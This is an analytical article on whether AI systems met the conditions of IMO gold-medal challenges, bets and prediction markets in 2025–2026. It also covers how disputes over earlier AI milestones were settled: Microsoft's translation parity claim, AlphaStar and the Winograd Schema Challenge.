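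ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, took part at the IMO's invitation. *Seed-Prover* (2025), the company's technical report, states that the IMO wanted all proofs by 18 July, two days after the second exam. By then ByteDance's systems had solved problems 2, 3, 4 and 5, worth 28 points. The IMO certified a score of 30, including partial credit on a fifth problem, which was a silver-medal result five points short of gold. The systems finished problem 1 after the deadline. The report's summary nevertheless gives the result as five problems out of six, and Harmonic's later paper describes it as a gold-medal score. Ignoring the deadline clearly loosens the criterion, but the change is easy to miss because the report states both figures accurately.

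The deadline already gave the system more time than the students had. A language model proposed answers for the problems that needed one, and human experts then translated the problems into formal statements. Once it had the translation, the system solved the geometry problem in two seconds. For problems 1, 3 and 4 it needed its heaviest setting, in which it starts from thousands of conjectures about a problem, tries to prove or disprove each, and accumulates proven facts over several days.

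Harmonic's system solved all five. *Aristotle* (2025) reports that people translated the problem statements by hand and the system then wrote proofs in Lean, with a separate program for geometry. Harmonic ran many copies in parallel. When an attempt failed, the system revised its plan based on what it had proved. It could also retrain itself on its failed attempts before trying again, as if a student could go home to study between attempts at the same problem.

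People who translate problems by hand can help the system without meaning to. Buzzard had warned that a team could choose how to state a problem in Lean, and might try several versions until its system made progress on one. He had emailed the organisers to suggest an official translation but had received no reply. An official translation would have made the formal entries easier to compare with each other, though not with the work of students, who have to use the ordinary wording.

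| Entry | Problems solved | Translation by people | Time and computing | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 4 (28 points) | Yes | Seconds for one problem, two to three days for each of the others | By computer, then Gowers and Myers |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 5 (35 points) | No | Two sessions of 4.5 hours; computing undisclosed | Three former medallists chosen by OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | 5 (35 points) | No | Within the 4.5-hour limit; computing undisclosed | IMO coordinators |
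| ByteDance, 2025 | 4 by the deadline (30 points with partial credit), 5 later | Yes | Up to several days | By computer, then the IMO |
| Harmonic, 2025 | 5 | Yes | Many parallel runs, with retraining between attempts | By computer |

In November 2025 another Chinese company, DeepSeek, reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had also solved five of the six problems. Outsiders could download and run this model, unlike the models OpenAI and Google had used in July. But by then the solutions had been on the web for four months. A later attempt is weaker evidence than one made during the contest, unless the developer can show that no solutions got into the training data.

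### An unusually lopsided set of problems

The gold cut-off adjusts for how difficult students find the problems. Epoch AI used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on whose scale 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal". He gave the five problems that the models solved ratings of 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and gave problem 6 a 50. An IMO normally has two hard problems, and only one other contest since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or below.

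AlphaProof narrowly missed gold in 2024 despite solving a problem rated 40, while the 2025 models got gold-level scores without solving anything rated above 25. Epoch AI concluded that the 2025 contest provided little evidence about whether AI had gained new abilities. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from the US olympiad in May. Epoch AI considered the models' reliability new, since they had to get five long proofs right with one submission for each.

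That seems right, and it makes the gold less informative than it sounds, but the result still counts as a gold. Students in 2025 took the same lopsided paper, and 46 of them also scored 35 points, so it would be unfair to decide after the event that AI systems should have had to solve harder problems.

### A medal, a score and a comparison

The IMO did not give any AI a medal, because medals go only to contestants. The 2026 rules treat deputy leaders similarly. They may ask to sit the exam, but they are not participants in the contest. A deputy leader who scored 42 would receive no medal, and this would not reflect on the quality of their mathematics. The companies were mostly careful to write of a gold-medal "level" or "standard". News reports were less careful, and Tomorrow's World Today wrote that both companies had achieved gold medals.

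The claim that the answers deserved a gold score is much stronger. For Google, it rests on the coordinators' marks and Dolinar's public confirmation. For OpenAI, it rests on the company's own markers and on proofs that anyone can read. Because the marking was informal, there is a small chance that a full coordination would have found a point to deduct, but with no actual error identified, that is a weak reason to reject either score. The achievement dates to 19 July 2025 if correct proofs are enough, or to 21 July if the IMO's confirmation is also required.

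Whether the performance was comparable with a student's remains disputed. Both companies say their models worked within the students' time limits, read the same problems and used no tools. Wei's statement that OpenAI had followed "the same rules as human contestants" is fair for what those rules cover. But the rules were written for people and do not limit how many copies of a model may work at once, and the companies did not disclose enough for anyone to judge how much that mattered.

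The grader's post suggests having someone outside the companies set the conditions and publish them in advance. In 2025 that would have meant agreeing before 15 July on a computing budget, a fixed prompt and a single run that would count, with an outsider watching. The companies cannot run such a test on the 2025 problems now, because the answers are public. Better-controlled tests on later problems can show what later models can do, but not how the July 2025 models would have done under the same controls.

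## Have the prizes and bets on an AI gold medal been met?

Years before the 2025 announcements, people wrote down what would count as an AI winning gold at the Olympiad, and some of them bet on it. Their rules lead to different verdicts on the same events. The 2025 results settled a well-known bet in favour of the man who had thought a gold more likely. They did not win either of the two public challenges created for an AI gold, and traders on one betting site came to treat "no" as almost certain.

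### The IMO Grand Challenge

The *IMO Grand Challenge* has the strictest rules, which were public by November 2021. A system receives the problems in a formal language and must answer with proofs in Lean. It needs a score that would have earned a human contestant gold. Like the students, it gets four and a half hours for each set of three problems. It can use any amount of computing but may not consult the internet. Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, must be able to check each one within ten minutes, which is about as long as a human marker needs for a student's solution, according to the proposal.

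Openness has been the condition that mattered most. Developers must make the AI open-source and publish it before the contest begins, and others must be able to reproduce its results easily. Meeting these requirements would have answered many of the questions outsiders still have about the 2025 entries. If anybody can download a program and run it on the new problems, they can see what it does without the developer's help, so it matters much less whether the developer picked the best of a hundred attempts or slipped in a hint.

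The rules also give no partial credit, so every problem is worth seven points or nothing. That made no difference in 2025, when the gold cut-off was 35, the score for five complete solutions. In 2026 the cut-off was 29, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026), and one member of the British team won gold with that score, from four complete solutions and a single point on problem 6. A system with the same four solutions would have scored 28 under the challenge's rules and needed a fifth for gold. In such a year the Grand Challenge is harder than the IMO itself, at least for a system that can earn partial credit.

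None of the 2025 entries met all the conditions. OpenAI and Google wrote their proofs in ordinary language and kept their models private. Harmonic had Lean proofs and announced in *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* that it was publishing them on the code-sharing site GitHub. But the rule requires a developer to release the system itself before the contest, so publishing the proofs afterwards does not satisfy it.

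On 21 July 2025, Eric Wieser wrote in the challenge's channel in the Zulip Chat Archive that he didn't think anyone was claiming to have met its presumed conditions. Kunvar Thaman agreed and counted two of the four criteria, Lean and reproducibility, as missing.

Wieser was right to write "presumed", because the challenge's page calls the rules "only a preliminary proposal". Another participant in the July discussion said that nobody had ever formally established rules, and thought the committee could relax the open-source condition a little, since what mattered was that others could verify and reproduce the result. In an earlier discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, someone had called the original condition ideal but perhaps not feasible, for example if the winning system depended on an organisation's only $1 billion model, and said the organisers would then have to adjust the rules to the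 technology.

That worry is reasonable, since a company is unlikely to give away a very expensive model to enter a contest with no prize money. But a looser condition would have to replace what openness provides, perhaps by having an outsider run the private model. No such change appears to have been adopted, and as of December 2026 there is no sign that the organisers have declared the challenge met.

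### The AIMO Prize

In November 2023 the trading firm XTX Markets put up $10 million for a similar goal. According to its announcement, *$10mn AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize Launches*, a grand prize of $5 million will go to the "first publicly-shared AI model" to enter an approved competition and perform at a standard equivalent to IMO gold. The other $5 million is for progress prizes for publicly shared models.

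The AIMO Prize website adds that models must receive the problems in the same form as human contestants and write solutions that people can read, so that an expert panel can grade them by the usual Olympiad criteria. In the discussion *AI Math Olympiad Prize*, Renshaw (2023) called this a big difference from the Grand Challenge, which uses formal problems and proofs rather than ordinary language.

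A single set of answers therefore cannot satisfy both. The Grand Challenge requires proofs in Lean, but a system that produces only Lean code is ineligible for the $5 million, which could go to one that writes its proofs in English. A developer who wanted both would have to enter twice or build a system that translates between Lean and English.

Google's 2025 entry came fairly close to meeting the AIMO rules, since its proofs were readable and IMO markers graded them. But the rules required entrants to share their models, and Google had not done so. XTX had created the fund to encourage open development, so a private model also failed to serve the prize's purpose. Outsiders could download DeepSeekMath-V2, but its result came from its developer's own test, not an approved competition.

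There is no sign that anyone has won the grand prize. Unlike the Grand Challenge, it has a sponsor with a reason to judge any claim carefully, because XTX would have to pay the winner.

### The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

The best-known bet on an AI gold came out of an argument in November 2021 between Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. They disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance and wanted a prediction on which they differed. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance of an AI gold in 2022–2025 at 8%. Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

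Yudkowsky and Christiano staked reputation instead of money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit, because he had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had. An observer who had trusted them equally might then give Yudkowsky's views twice the weight of Christiano's. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome a probability of 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Christiano added that it would also be reasonable to change one's mind much less, as neither of them had thought about the question very carefully.

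Yudkowsky originally estimated the chance that the Grand Challenge would be met. When he noticed its open-source condition, he called it a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make a prediction false even if the technical capability existed. He then applied his 16% estimate to the capability alone. This loosened the criteria, but he made the change publicly, more than three years before there was a result to dispute, and Christiano accepted it.

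The final wording was still slightly ambiguous. Christiano summarised the event as an AI built before the contest being able to get a gold "under time controls etc. of grand challenge". If the "etc." included formal proofs, OpenAI and Google had not met the terms.

Traders found another ambiguity early in 2025. The prediction site Manifold, where people bet mostly with play money, had a question about the bet, titled *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. One trader argued that a new OpenAI model could settle the question immediately by getting a gold-level score on the 2024 problems, provided it had never seen them. Eric Neyman replied that the AI had to exist before the contest it was tested on. Christiano agreed and said that at this point he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

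To deal with such problems, the Manifold question was set to resolve to "yes" if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. When OpenAI announced its score in July 2025, a commenter under Christiano's post thought the result did not yet meet the standards of the bet but came close to a win for Yudkowsky. The market had jumped to 93%. According to another comment there, it later resolved to "yes", with Christiano confirming.

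This resolution is very firm, because Christiano had thought the event unlikely and conceded against his own interest. The two bettors were entitled to decide what they had meant by "etc.", though an outsider might still read it more strictly.

### Gold without the hardest problem

Christiano also gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the same contests. The outcome matched this forecast, since none of the gold-level entries solved problem 6 in 2025.

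He would have preferred to choose the hardest problem after seeing the paper, but thought it better to commit to a procedure. The procedure picks problem 3 if problem 6 is geometry, or if problem 3 is combinatorics and problem 6 is algebra. Otherwise it picks problem 6. It was simple to apply in 2025, when problem 6 was a combinatorics question about covering a grid with tiles. Epoch AI judged that problem much harder than anything an AI had solved before.

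At the 2024 contest, AlphaProof solved problem 6, which almost no student solved. But problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so Christiano's procedure picks problem 3, which AlphaProof did not solve. The forecast would therefore have counted as unmet even if AlphaProof had met the time limit, which it did not, because it took days over its proofs.

Christiano's exception was sensible when he wrote it. He expected some kinds of algebra problem to be hard for people and easy for machines, and he wanted a problem that would be hard for both. He also saw that gold was the target more affected by chance. With four contests, a machine might get an exam on which most of the problems happened to suit it.

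One commenter, a former jury member of the Romanian Master of Mathematics competition, thought a specialised program might score 35 points on the 2015 IMO paper while being nowhere near able to solve the combinatorics problem at the end. In 2025, OpenAI's and Google's models also scored 35 points and did not solve a combinatorics problem, but they were language models, not the collection of special-purpose solvers the commenter had in mind.

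Christiano had also written down how he would interpret such a result. A gold would raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. If an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, he would raise it by less. He made this distinction before the mixed result arrived, so nobody could fairly accuse him of inventing it to soften a defeat.

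The credit was still uneven. Yudkowsky had given no probability for the hardest problem, so Christiano got no credit for being right about it.

### Markets that relied on other people's verdicts

On Polymarket, where people bet real money, the equivalent question for 2025 would resolve to "yes" if "any AI gets a gold medal" by the end of the year. The rules also named the Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize as the resolution sources, so one of those two had to show that an AI had won. Somebody who missed that requirement might have expected to be paid in July. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a page of trading data, records 929 traders and about $1 million in volume. In the last trades listed there, a share that would pay $1 if the question resolved to "no" cost 99.9 cents.

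This price is consistent with Manifold's "yes". Traders could accept all of OpenAI's and Google's proofs and still buy "no", because both models were private and neither the Grand Challenge nor the AIMO Prize was likely to recognise a private model.

Kalshi's market *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* had a similar rule, naming the "IMO Grand Challenge Committee" and XTX Markets as the bodies that would verify the outcome. Relying on an outside authority means a betting site doesn't have to judge proofs itself, but it works best when the authority is likely to announce a decision. The Grand Challenge had only provisional rules, and traders can't tell whether a silent committee has considered the evidence and rejected it.

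Polymarket used the same rule for its 2026 market, *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* A copy of the page saved after that July's perfect scores shows the chance of "yes" as 15% in one place and 22% in another. Trading totaled only about $10,000, so these figures are a poor guide to informed opinion, but they do show that a perfect score was not enough to make traders expect a "yes".

Since March 2021, Metaculus users had been forecasting a version with the openness condition in its title, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021). It had attracted 296 forecasters, whose estimate at one point was 15 August 2026. The private models of July 2025 could not settle the question, whatever their scores, because they were not open-source.

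### Could the public have done it?

Another Manifold question, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), led to a sharper argument. It asked whether at least some members of the public could use an AI to produce gold-medal solutions once the problems were online. A model counted as "publicly accessible" if the public knew about it and some people outside the lab could run it, even if most people could not.

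The question's creator, who goes by Lovre, resolved it to "no" on 29 July 2025, saying the answer was clear from MathArena's tests, in which no public model came near gold. A trader objected that Huang and Yang had just reported solving five of the six problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public model, and argued that people should have a little longer to try clever prompts.

Lovre answered that Huang and Yang had given the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times. Anyone writing prompts after the contest can look up the answers and nudge a model towards them, even without meaning to. Lovre joked that a prompt containing the solutions and asking the model to repeat them was certain to work on all six problems.

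The objector had a case on the literal wording. The question was about what members of the public could get a model to do once the problems were online, and it did not forbid prompts written after that. But months earlier, before the result, Lovre had explained that the intention was to minimise how much information about the contest could reach the model. That explanation favours "no". The challenge was disputed because the answer depended on whether traders went by the question's wording or its stated purpose.

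The later abstract of Huang and Yang's paper makes the literal case somewhat stronger, since it reports that the method works with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. GPT-5 would not help, because OpenAI released it in August, after the contest.

Lovre also proposed a good test. If exactly the same prompting strategy got one of the same models to gold or close to it on the 2026 problems, Lovre would admit the error and pay everyone who had bet on "yes" twice what they would have won. Nobody could have tailored a 2025 prompt to the 2026 problems, so success would show that the method did not depend on knowing the answers.

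Traders on a similar question, *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, argued about whether the surrounding program should count as part of the model. One trader, who admitted having a stake in the outcome, thought Huang and Yang's elaborate procedure should disqualify their result unless they had announced it before the contest. The result has trouble meeting a condition about what was available beforehand on either view, because the later procedure is outside help if the test-taker is the model alone, and if it is the whole system, that system did not exist until the problems were public.

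### The perfect scores of 2026

The next Olympiad took place in Shanghai, and students sat the papers on 15 and 16 July 2026. It was the largest so far, with 117 teams, according to MAA's *Team USA takes second place at 67th IMO* (2026). Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote) then announced that their systems had scored 42 out of 42.

The 2025 results had no points to spare, but a score of 42 was 13 points above the 2026 gold cut-off. A strict marker could have rejected one of the six proofs entirely and taken six points off another, and the total would still have earned gold. The paper was not easy, either. On the British team, which came equal eighth, one student got full marks on both problem 3 and problem 6, and the other five got full marks on neither.

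The marking was also more official than OpenAI's. *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026), a promotional article on the Chinese news site 中华网, states that the IMO specially invited Huawei, and quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, congratulating the company on its solutions' "perfect score of 42 points". The article describes this as winning a gold medal, but Dolinar's quoted words mention only the solutions and their score, much like his 2025 statement about Google.

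Xiaohongshu likewise credited the IMO's "official judging process" in a statement quoted in The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The company added that the test strictly forbade human intervention. InternetUA reported that the companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and that the companies had to submit their answers by a deadline.

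These arrangements sound better than those of 2025, but the public descriptions come mainly from the companies and the press. Neither InternetUA nor 中华网 reports how long the deadline was, and it could have been four and a half hours per paper or several days. The IMO's regulations state its aims as finding and encouraging gifted young people, and they are written for a contest among students. A fuller account from the organisers would need to cover the deadline, the tools allowed, who marked the answers and how anyone checked that people had not intervened.

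The use of tools matters especially in judging Huawei's result. 钟 (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*, describes Huawei's entry as an agent built for competitions, not a general-purpose model. It could turn a problem into a formal representation, check intermediate results, and use outside programs for symbolic calculation and geometric drawing. Students have no such help, and neither did OpenAI's model in 2025. The agent's score was still perfect, but it was earned under different conditions from the students' scores.

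钟 called Huawei's system the first AI agent with a perfect score, while Xiaohongshu claimed the first perfect score by a large language model under official judging. Both claims can be true because each defines a different category.

For the older challenges, it matters more that RedNote's model was not open when the contest began. According to Chen, the company promised to open-source dots-note-3.0 "in the near future". That would be too late for the Grand Challenge's 2026 deadline, but if the company keeps its promise, people could enter the same model at a later Olympiad.

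The investor Deedy Das ran models on the problems himself and reported four other perfect scores. One was by Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, a company known for letting people download its models. If Kimi K3's weights were available before 15 July, it is a more natural candidate for an open-model challenge than either of the officially marked systems. But InternetUA's report on Das's runs does not state how long they took, what they cost or who marked the answers. The running time matters because a model that needed two days for a paper would fail the Grand Challenge's time limit even with perfect proofs.

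All these results came too late to affect Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem, which covered contests only up to 2025. His 4% estimate was right for that period, but machines were solving complete papers one year after it ended.

### An olympiad that wrote rules for machines

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, another contest for school students, wrote separate rules for AI models in 2026. Under the rules of IOAI (2026), a model that the public cannot use gets a percentile score and a place in the ranking for reference, but it cannot win an award. Eligible models receive a gold, silver or bronze certificate.

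IOAI takes a middle position on openness. It would accept a commercial model that anybody can pay to use but nobody can download, which the Grand Challenge would exclude. OpenAI's and Google's models of July 2025 would have met neither standard, though they would have received an official ranking under IOAI's.

The rules also let a company disclose information about its process to the jury in confidence, and the ranking shows which entries had a process that the jury verified. In 2025, the IMO vouched for proofs but could not vouch for methods. Outsiders still have to trust the jury, because IOAI will not publish the private data without the company's consent.

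IOAI also makes any comparison between AI and people itself, "in bounded form", and publishes the verified rankings after the contest on its own timetable. Companies can presumably still promote their own results, but readers will be able to check their claims against an official statement. Although the rules do not make an AI's performance equivalent to a student's, they settle in advance what can be claimed for each kind of entry, which nobody had done for machines at the 2025 IMO.

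### The verdicts compared

| Rulebook | Missing condition | Verdict | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge, public by 2021 | Open system released before the contest; OpenAI and Google also lacked formal proofs | No sign that it has been met | Open in December 2026 |
| AIMO grand prize, 2023 | Publicly shared model with a gold-level result in an approved competition | No sign of an award | Open in December 2026 |
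| Christiano–Yudkowsky bet on gold, 2022 | None, as Christiano read the terms | Met | July 2025 contest |
| Christiano's forecast on the hardest problem, 2022 | A solution to problem 6 in 2025 | Not met | Period ended in 2025 |
| Manifold question on public models, 2025 | Gold-level proofs without help from people who could look up the answers | Resolved "no", disputed | 29 July 2025 |
| Polymarket question for 2025 | Confirmation from the Grand Challenge or AIMO | "No" at 99.9 cents in the last trades listed | Deadline 31 December 2025 |
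| Polymarket question for 2026 | Confirmation from the Grand Challenge or AIMO | "Yes" at 15–22% after the perfect scores | Deadline 31 December 2026 |
| Metaculus question on open-source AI, 2021 | An open-source system | Not met by OpenAI or Google | July 2025 contest |

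## How were disputes over other AI challenges settled?

In 2018 and 2019, researchers reported that AI systems had reached or neared human level at translating news, playing the computer game StarCraft II and working out what pronouns refer to. Critics disputed each result, and further tests followed. These gave fairly clear answers for translation and StarCraft II, where critics had objected to the conditions. Further tests helped much less with pronouns, because critics doubted that the original test measured common sense, as its designers had intended.

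### Microsoft's claim about Chinese news

In March 2018, Hassan, Aue and colleagues at Microsoft announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. They acknowledged that people generally thought this goal unattainable and that earlier announcements of this kind had been too optimistic.

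Matching human translators was an old goal without an agreed criterion, so Hassan and colleagues proposed one. They said a machine reaches "human parity" if the scores people give its translations of a set of test sentences do not differ significantly from the scores they give human translations. Hassan and colleagues published this criterion along with their result, so critics could not object to it beforehand, whereas Jones and Bergen preregistered a similar rule for GPT-4.5.

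The test sentences came from a set of 2,001 that WMT, a yearly conference with a contest for translation systems, had used in 2017. Bilingual crowd workers, who do small paid jobs online, saw one Chinese sentence at a time with one English translation and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0, and a human translation that Microsoft had commissioned averaged 68.5.

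The choice of human translation mattered because WMT's own, which contained known errors, averaged only 62.1, and the machine would have beaten it easily. Hassan and colleagues compared their system with the better human translation and did not claim parity for other languages or other kinds of text. They released their data, and two other groups used it to check the claim within months.

### Whole articles and original Chinese

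Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) suspected that judges who saw one sentence at a time were missing errors. For *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* they had professional translators compare pairs of translations, one by a person and one by Microsoft's system. Some judges also read the Chinese original and chose the translation that better expressed its meaning. Others saw only the two translations and chose the better English. The table leaves out ties.

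| Question | Text shown | Preferred the human | Preferred the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Single sentences | 86 | 103 |
| Meaning | Whole articles | 104 | 74 |
| Quality of English | Single sentences | 106 | 66 |
| Quality of English | Whole articles | 99 | 44 |

Even professionals had no significant preference between the human and machine translations when judging the meaning of single sentences, which agrees with Microsoft's result. When they judged whole articles, they preferred the human translation 58% of the time. They also preferred the human's English in single sentences. Microsoft could easily have missed this difference because it asked only about meaning.

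One article was about an app for getting people to move their parked cars. The human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. In six sentences, Microsoft's system called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Someone judging a single sentence might accept any of these names, but someone reading the whole article would think it was about three apps. The system made this kind of mistake because it translated each sentence separately.

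Läubli and colleagues said that they had not directly replicated Microsoft's experiment. They had changed the judges, the question and the amount of text, so their result did not mean that Microsoft had made an error.

*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) reported a different problem. About half of the Chinese test sentences were originally written in English. WMT's organisers had people translate them into Chinese, and Microsoft's system then translated them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than text originally written in the language, so these sentences were probably easier for a machine to translate.

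Toral and colleagues asked two professional translators and three bilingual researchers to rank a human translation and machine translations by Microsoft and Google, with the neighbouring sentences in view. On text originally written in Chinese, the human translation ranked significantly above Microsoft's. On text originally written in English, Microsoft's ranked slightly higher, but not significantly. The professionals saw a wider gap between human and machine translation than the researchers did, and they agreed with each other more often.

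Toral and colleagues admit that five judges and one language pair provide limited evidence. Their best evidence came from reanalysing the scores given by Microsoft's own crowd workers. When they analysed only the sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored about five points out of 100 higher than the machine translation, a statistically significant difference.

Microsoft's claim was therefore true by its own definition and for its own mixture of sentences, but false for what most people would understand by "translating Chinese news", which is translating news originally written in Chinese. Critics didn't have to accuse Microsoft of misreporting, and Hassan even commented on Toral and colleagues' paper. The two sides hadn't agreed on a retest in advance, but the open data served much the same purpose because critics could change one condition and keep the rest the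 same.

The machine may also have been compared with poor human translations. Toral and colleagues found mistakes in the ones Microsoft used, such as "Take a look of the astounding architecture", and suspected that inexperienced translators had written them or had merely corrected a machine's output. They recommended that future tests use text originally written in the source language, show judges whole documents, and employ professionals as both judges and translators.

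Similar arguments continued over later systems, and *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) examined the question for WMT's 2019 contest. The 2018 retests established that the parity Microsoft's system achieved in March 2018 was limited to isolated sentences from a partly unsuitable test set. They are a poor guide to translation in 2026, since current language models can read a whole article before translating any of it.

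### AlphaStar's eyes and hands

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players build an economy and command an army at the same time, without taking turns. In January 2019, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professional players, TLO and MaNa, according to Packt Hub. AI researchers had wanted to beat top professionals because no earlier program had come close to their skill.

Critics accepted that AlphaStar had won but complained about how it saw and acted. A person sees only the part of the map on the screen and has to move the view to see the rest. AlphaStar could take in more of the map at once and issue bursts of precise commands faster than human hands can. The game has no rules limiting either, because players' eyes and fingers normally do so. The Olympiad's time limit has a similar gap when machines take part.

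DeepMind responded by tightening the conditions. Its post *AlphaStar* (30 October 2019) described the January program as preliminary and announced a new version that viewed the game through a camera, much as people do, and had stricter limits on how often it could act. DeepMind had worked with TLO on these constraints, according to the part of the announcement quoted in Boing Boing's *AI plays StarCraft II at "Grandmaster" level* (2019).

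The new AlphaStar played on Battle.net, the game's official server, on the same maps as human players. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, with each of the game's three races, which have different units and call for different strategies. The research paper *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. DeepMind also released recordings of all the games, so anyone who doubted that the program had kept to the limits could watch them.

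TLO was a good choice of adviser because he knew what a professional can physically do and, having lost in January, had no obvious reason to be lenient. He was only one player and could not speak for everyone who complained, and DeepMind chose him, but people who had objected to the camera and the speed now had a result without those advantages. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games similarly answered a complaint about the length of the Turing test.

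DeepMind made the conditions harder in the new test, but it also changed the criterion in a way that made the required result easier in one respect. In January AlphaStar had to beat two particular professionals, while in October it had to earn a high rank by playing the public. Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI* put it within the top 0.15% of about 90,000 players in Europe, or roughly the best 135, but noted that it could not beat the very best.

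October 2019 is a sound date for meeting a challenge to reach Grandmaster under limits like a person's. Neither set of games is enough to show that the program could beat top professionals under those limits, because it won in January without them and its October ranking did not come from a match against the best players. The program, the opponents and the format had also changed by October, so comparing the two sets of games doesn't show whether the wider view and faster commands caused the January wins.

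### Sentences that seemed to need common sense

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as a replacement for the Turing test, and Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern described it in detail in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, published in 2012. They disliked the Turing test's reliance on deception and wanted a test that didn't need expert judges. In their test, a machine must work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" must mean the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", "it" must mean the suitcase.

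Every question belongs to such a pair, and the machine is given one of the two sentences at random. A simple trick, such as always choosing the noun nearest the pronoun, would be right for one sentence and wrong for the other, so it would score about 50%. Levesque and colleagues also tried to avoid sentences that a program could answer from word associations. For example, they rejected a pair about a racecar and a school bus because a program could link "fast" with "racecar" without using the rest of the sentence.

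To pass the Winograd Schema Challenge, a program had to come near human accuracy, presumably close to 100%, on sentences that its developers had not seen. For a 2016 contest, the *Updated Winograd Schema Challenge Contest Rules* offered $25,000 for scoring 90% in each of two rounds. The organisers' report, *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, adds that a winner could not be more than 5% worse than people.

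Four teams entered six programs, and the best answered 58% of the first round's 60 questions correctly, after the organisers had fixed a punctuation problem in the input. No program came close to qualifying for the second round, so it never took place. The organisers offered another contest in 2018, but the sponsor later withdrew and the prize lapsed, according to the contest's website, Commonsense Reasoning.

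### A passing score, and doubts about it

Language models then improved quickly. On a standard collection of 273 sentences, the best accuracy rose from 72.5% in May 2019 to 90.1% that November, according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022). People score around 95%, so the November result would have met both of the prize's thresholds, each by 0.1 percentage points.

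The test did not meet the condition that the sentences be new, because the 273 sentences had been on the web for years and language models learn from text on the web. A strict judge could therefore have asked for a retest on hidden questions. Such a retest was possible, because Davis had written 60 more schemas for a contest and never published them.

Davis and Morgenstern, two of the challenge's designers, co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, which accepts that AI had largely overcome the challenge as they had first stated it. They had little to gain from conceding this, because they had hoped that a machine would need common sense to succeed and did not believe that the models that succeeded had it.

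Their original proposal left room for this disagreement. It did not require any particular method, and if statistical methods worked better than explicit knowledge, "so be it". But under the same proposal, a system that used statistics alone, without knowledge of the world or anything like reasoning, was contrary to the spirit of the test. A language model learns from statistical patterns in text. People disagree about whether what it learns amounts to knowledge of the world, and its score on the test can't settle the question.

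In *Back to Square One* (2021), Elazar, Zhang and colleagues investigated how the models were succeeding. They retrained the kind of model that had scored 90.1%, and it scored 89.7% on 272 of the sentences. When they gave credit only if the model answered both sentences of a pair correctly, its score fell to 79.4%. Guessing would score 25% under this rule.

The lower score is only weak evidence that the model was using a trick. The two percentages mean that the model made 28 mistakes, each in a different pair. In those 28 pairs it chose the same noun both times, as if the changed word made no difference. But 28 random mistakes among 136 pairs would also rarely fall twice in the same pair.

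Another experiment removed the nouns, so the model saw only "doesn't fit into because it is too large" and had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. According to Elazar and colleagues, the model should have had no basis for choosing, but it still got 40% of pairs right. This suggests that clues in the wording helped, although a person who saw the two options in that example could also make a good guess.

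When Elazar and colleagues cut the sentences down further, to fragments such as "because it is too large", the model got 34% of pairs right. Other researchers had already identified 37 sentences solvable by word association. Without those, the score on the fragments dropped to 25%, the same as guessing, while accuracy on the full sentences stayed at 89%. The test was flawed because some sentences could be solved by word association, but this doesn't account for most of the model's success.

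The effect of training is harder to dismiss. The model had been trained on about 40,000 similar questions from *WinoGrande* (2019), a much larger collection that crowd workers had helped write. Elazar and colleagues also tested models without this training, using a modified version of the task. On WinoGrande's sentences, none did better than chance when both answers in a pair had to be right. They concluded that much of the models' skill came from training on such questions, which people don't need.

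Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that the models did no better than chance is fair for WinoGrande but too strong for the original Winograd challenge. On the original sentences, the best model without task-specific training got 58% of pairs right, more than twice the rate expected from guessing. The researchers gave this result less weight because they had found clues to the answers in those sentences.

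### Why a harder test did not end the argument

WinoGrande was meant as a more demanding retest, with questions filtered by software to remove those with telltale clues. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports scores of 94% for people, 79.1% for the first good model and 87.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4. The new test briefly restored a gap between people and machines. It could not show what closing the gap would mean, because a model that reached 94% would raise the same doubts as the one that reached 90% on the original test.

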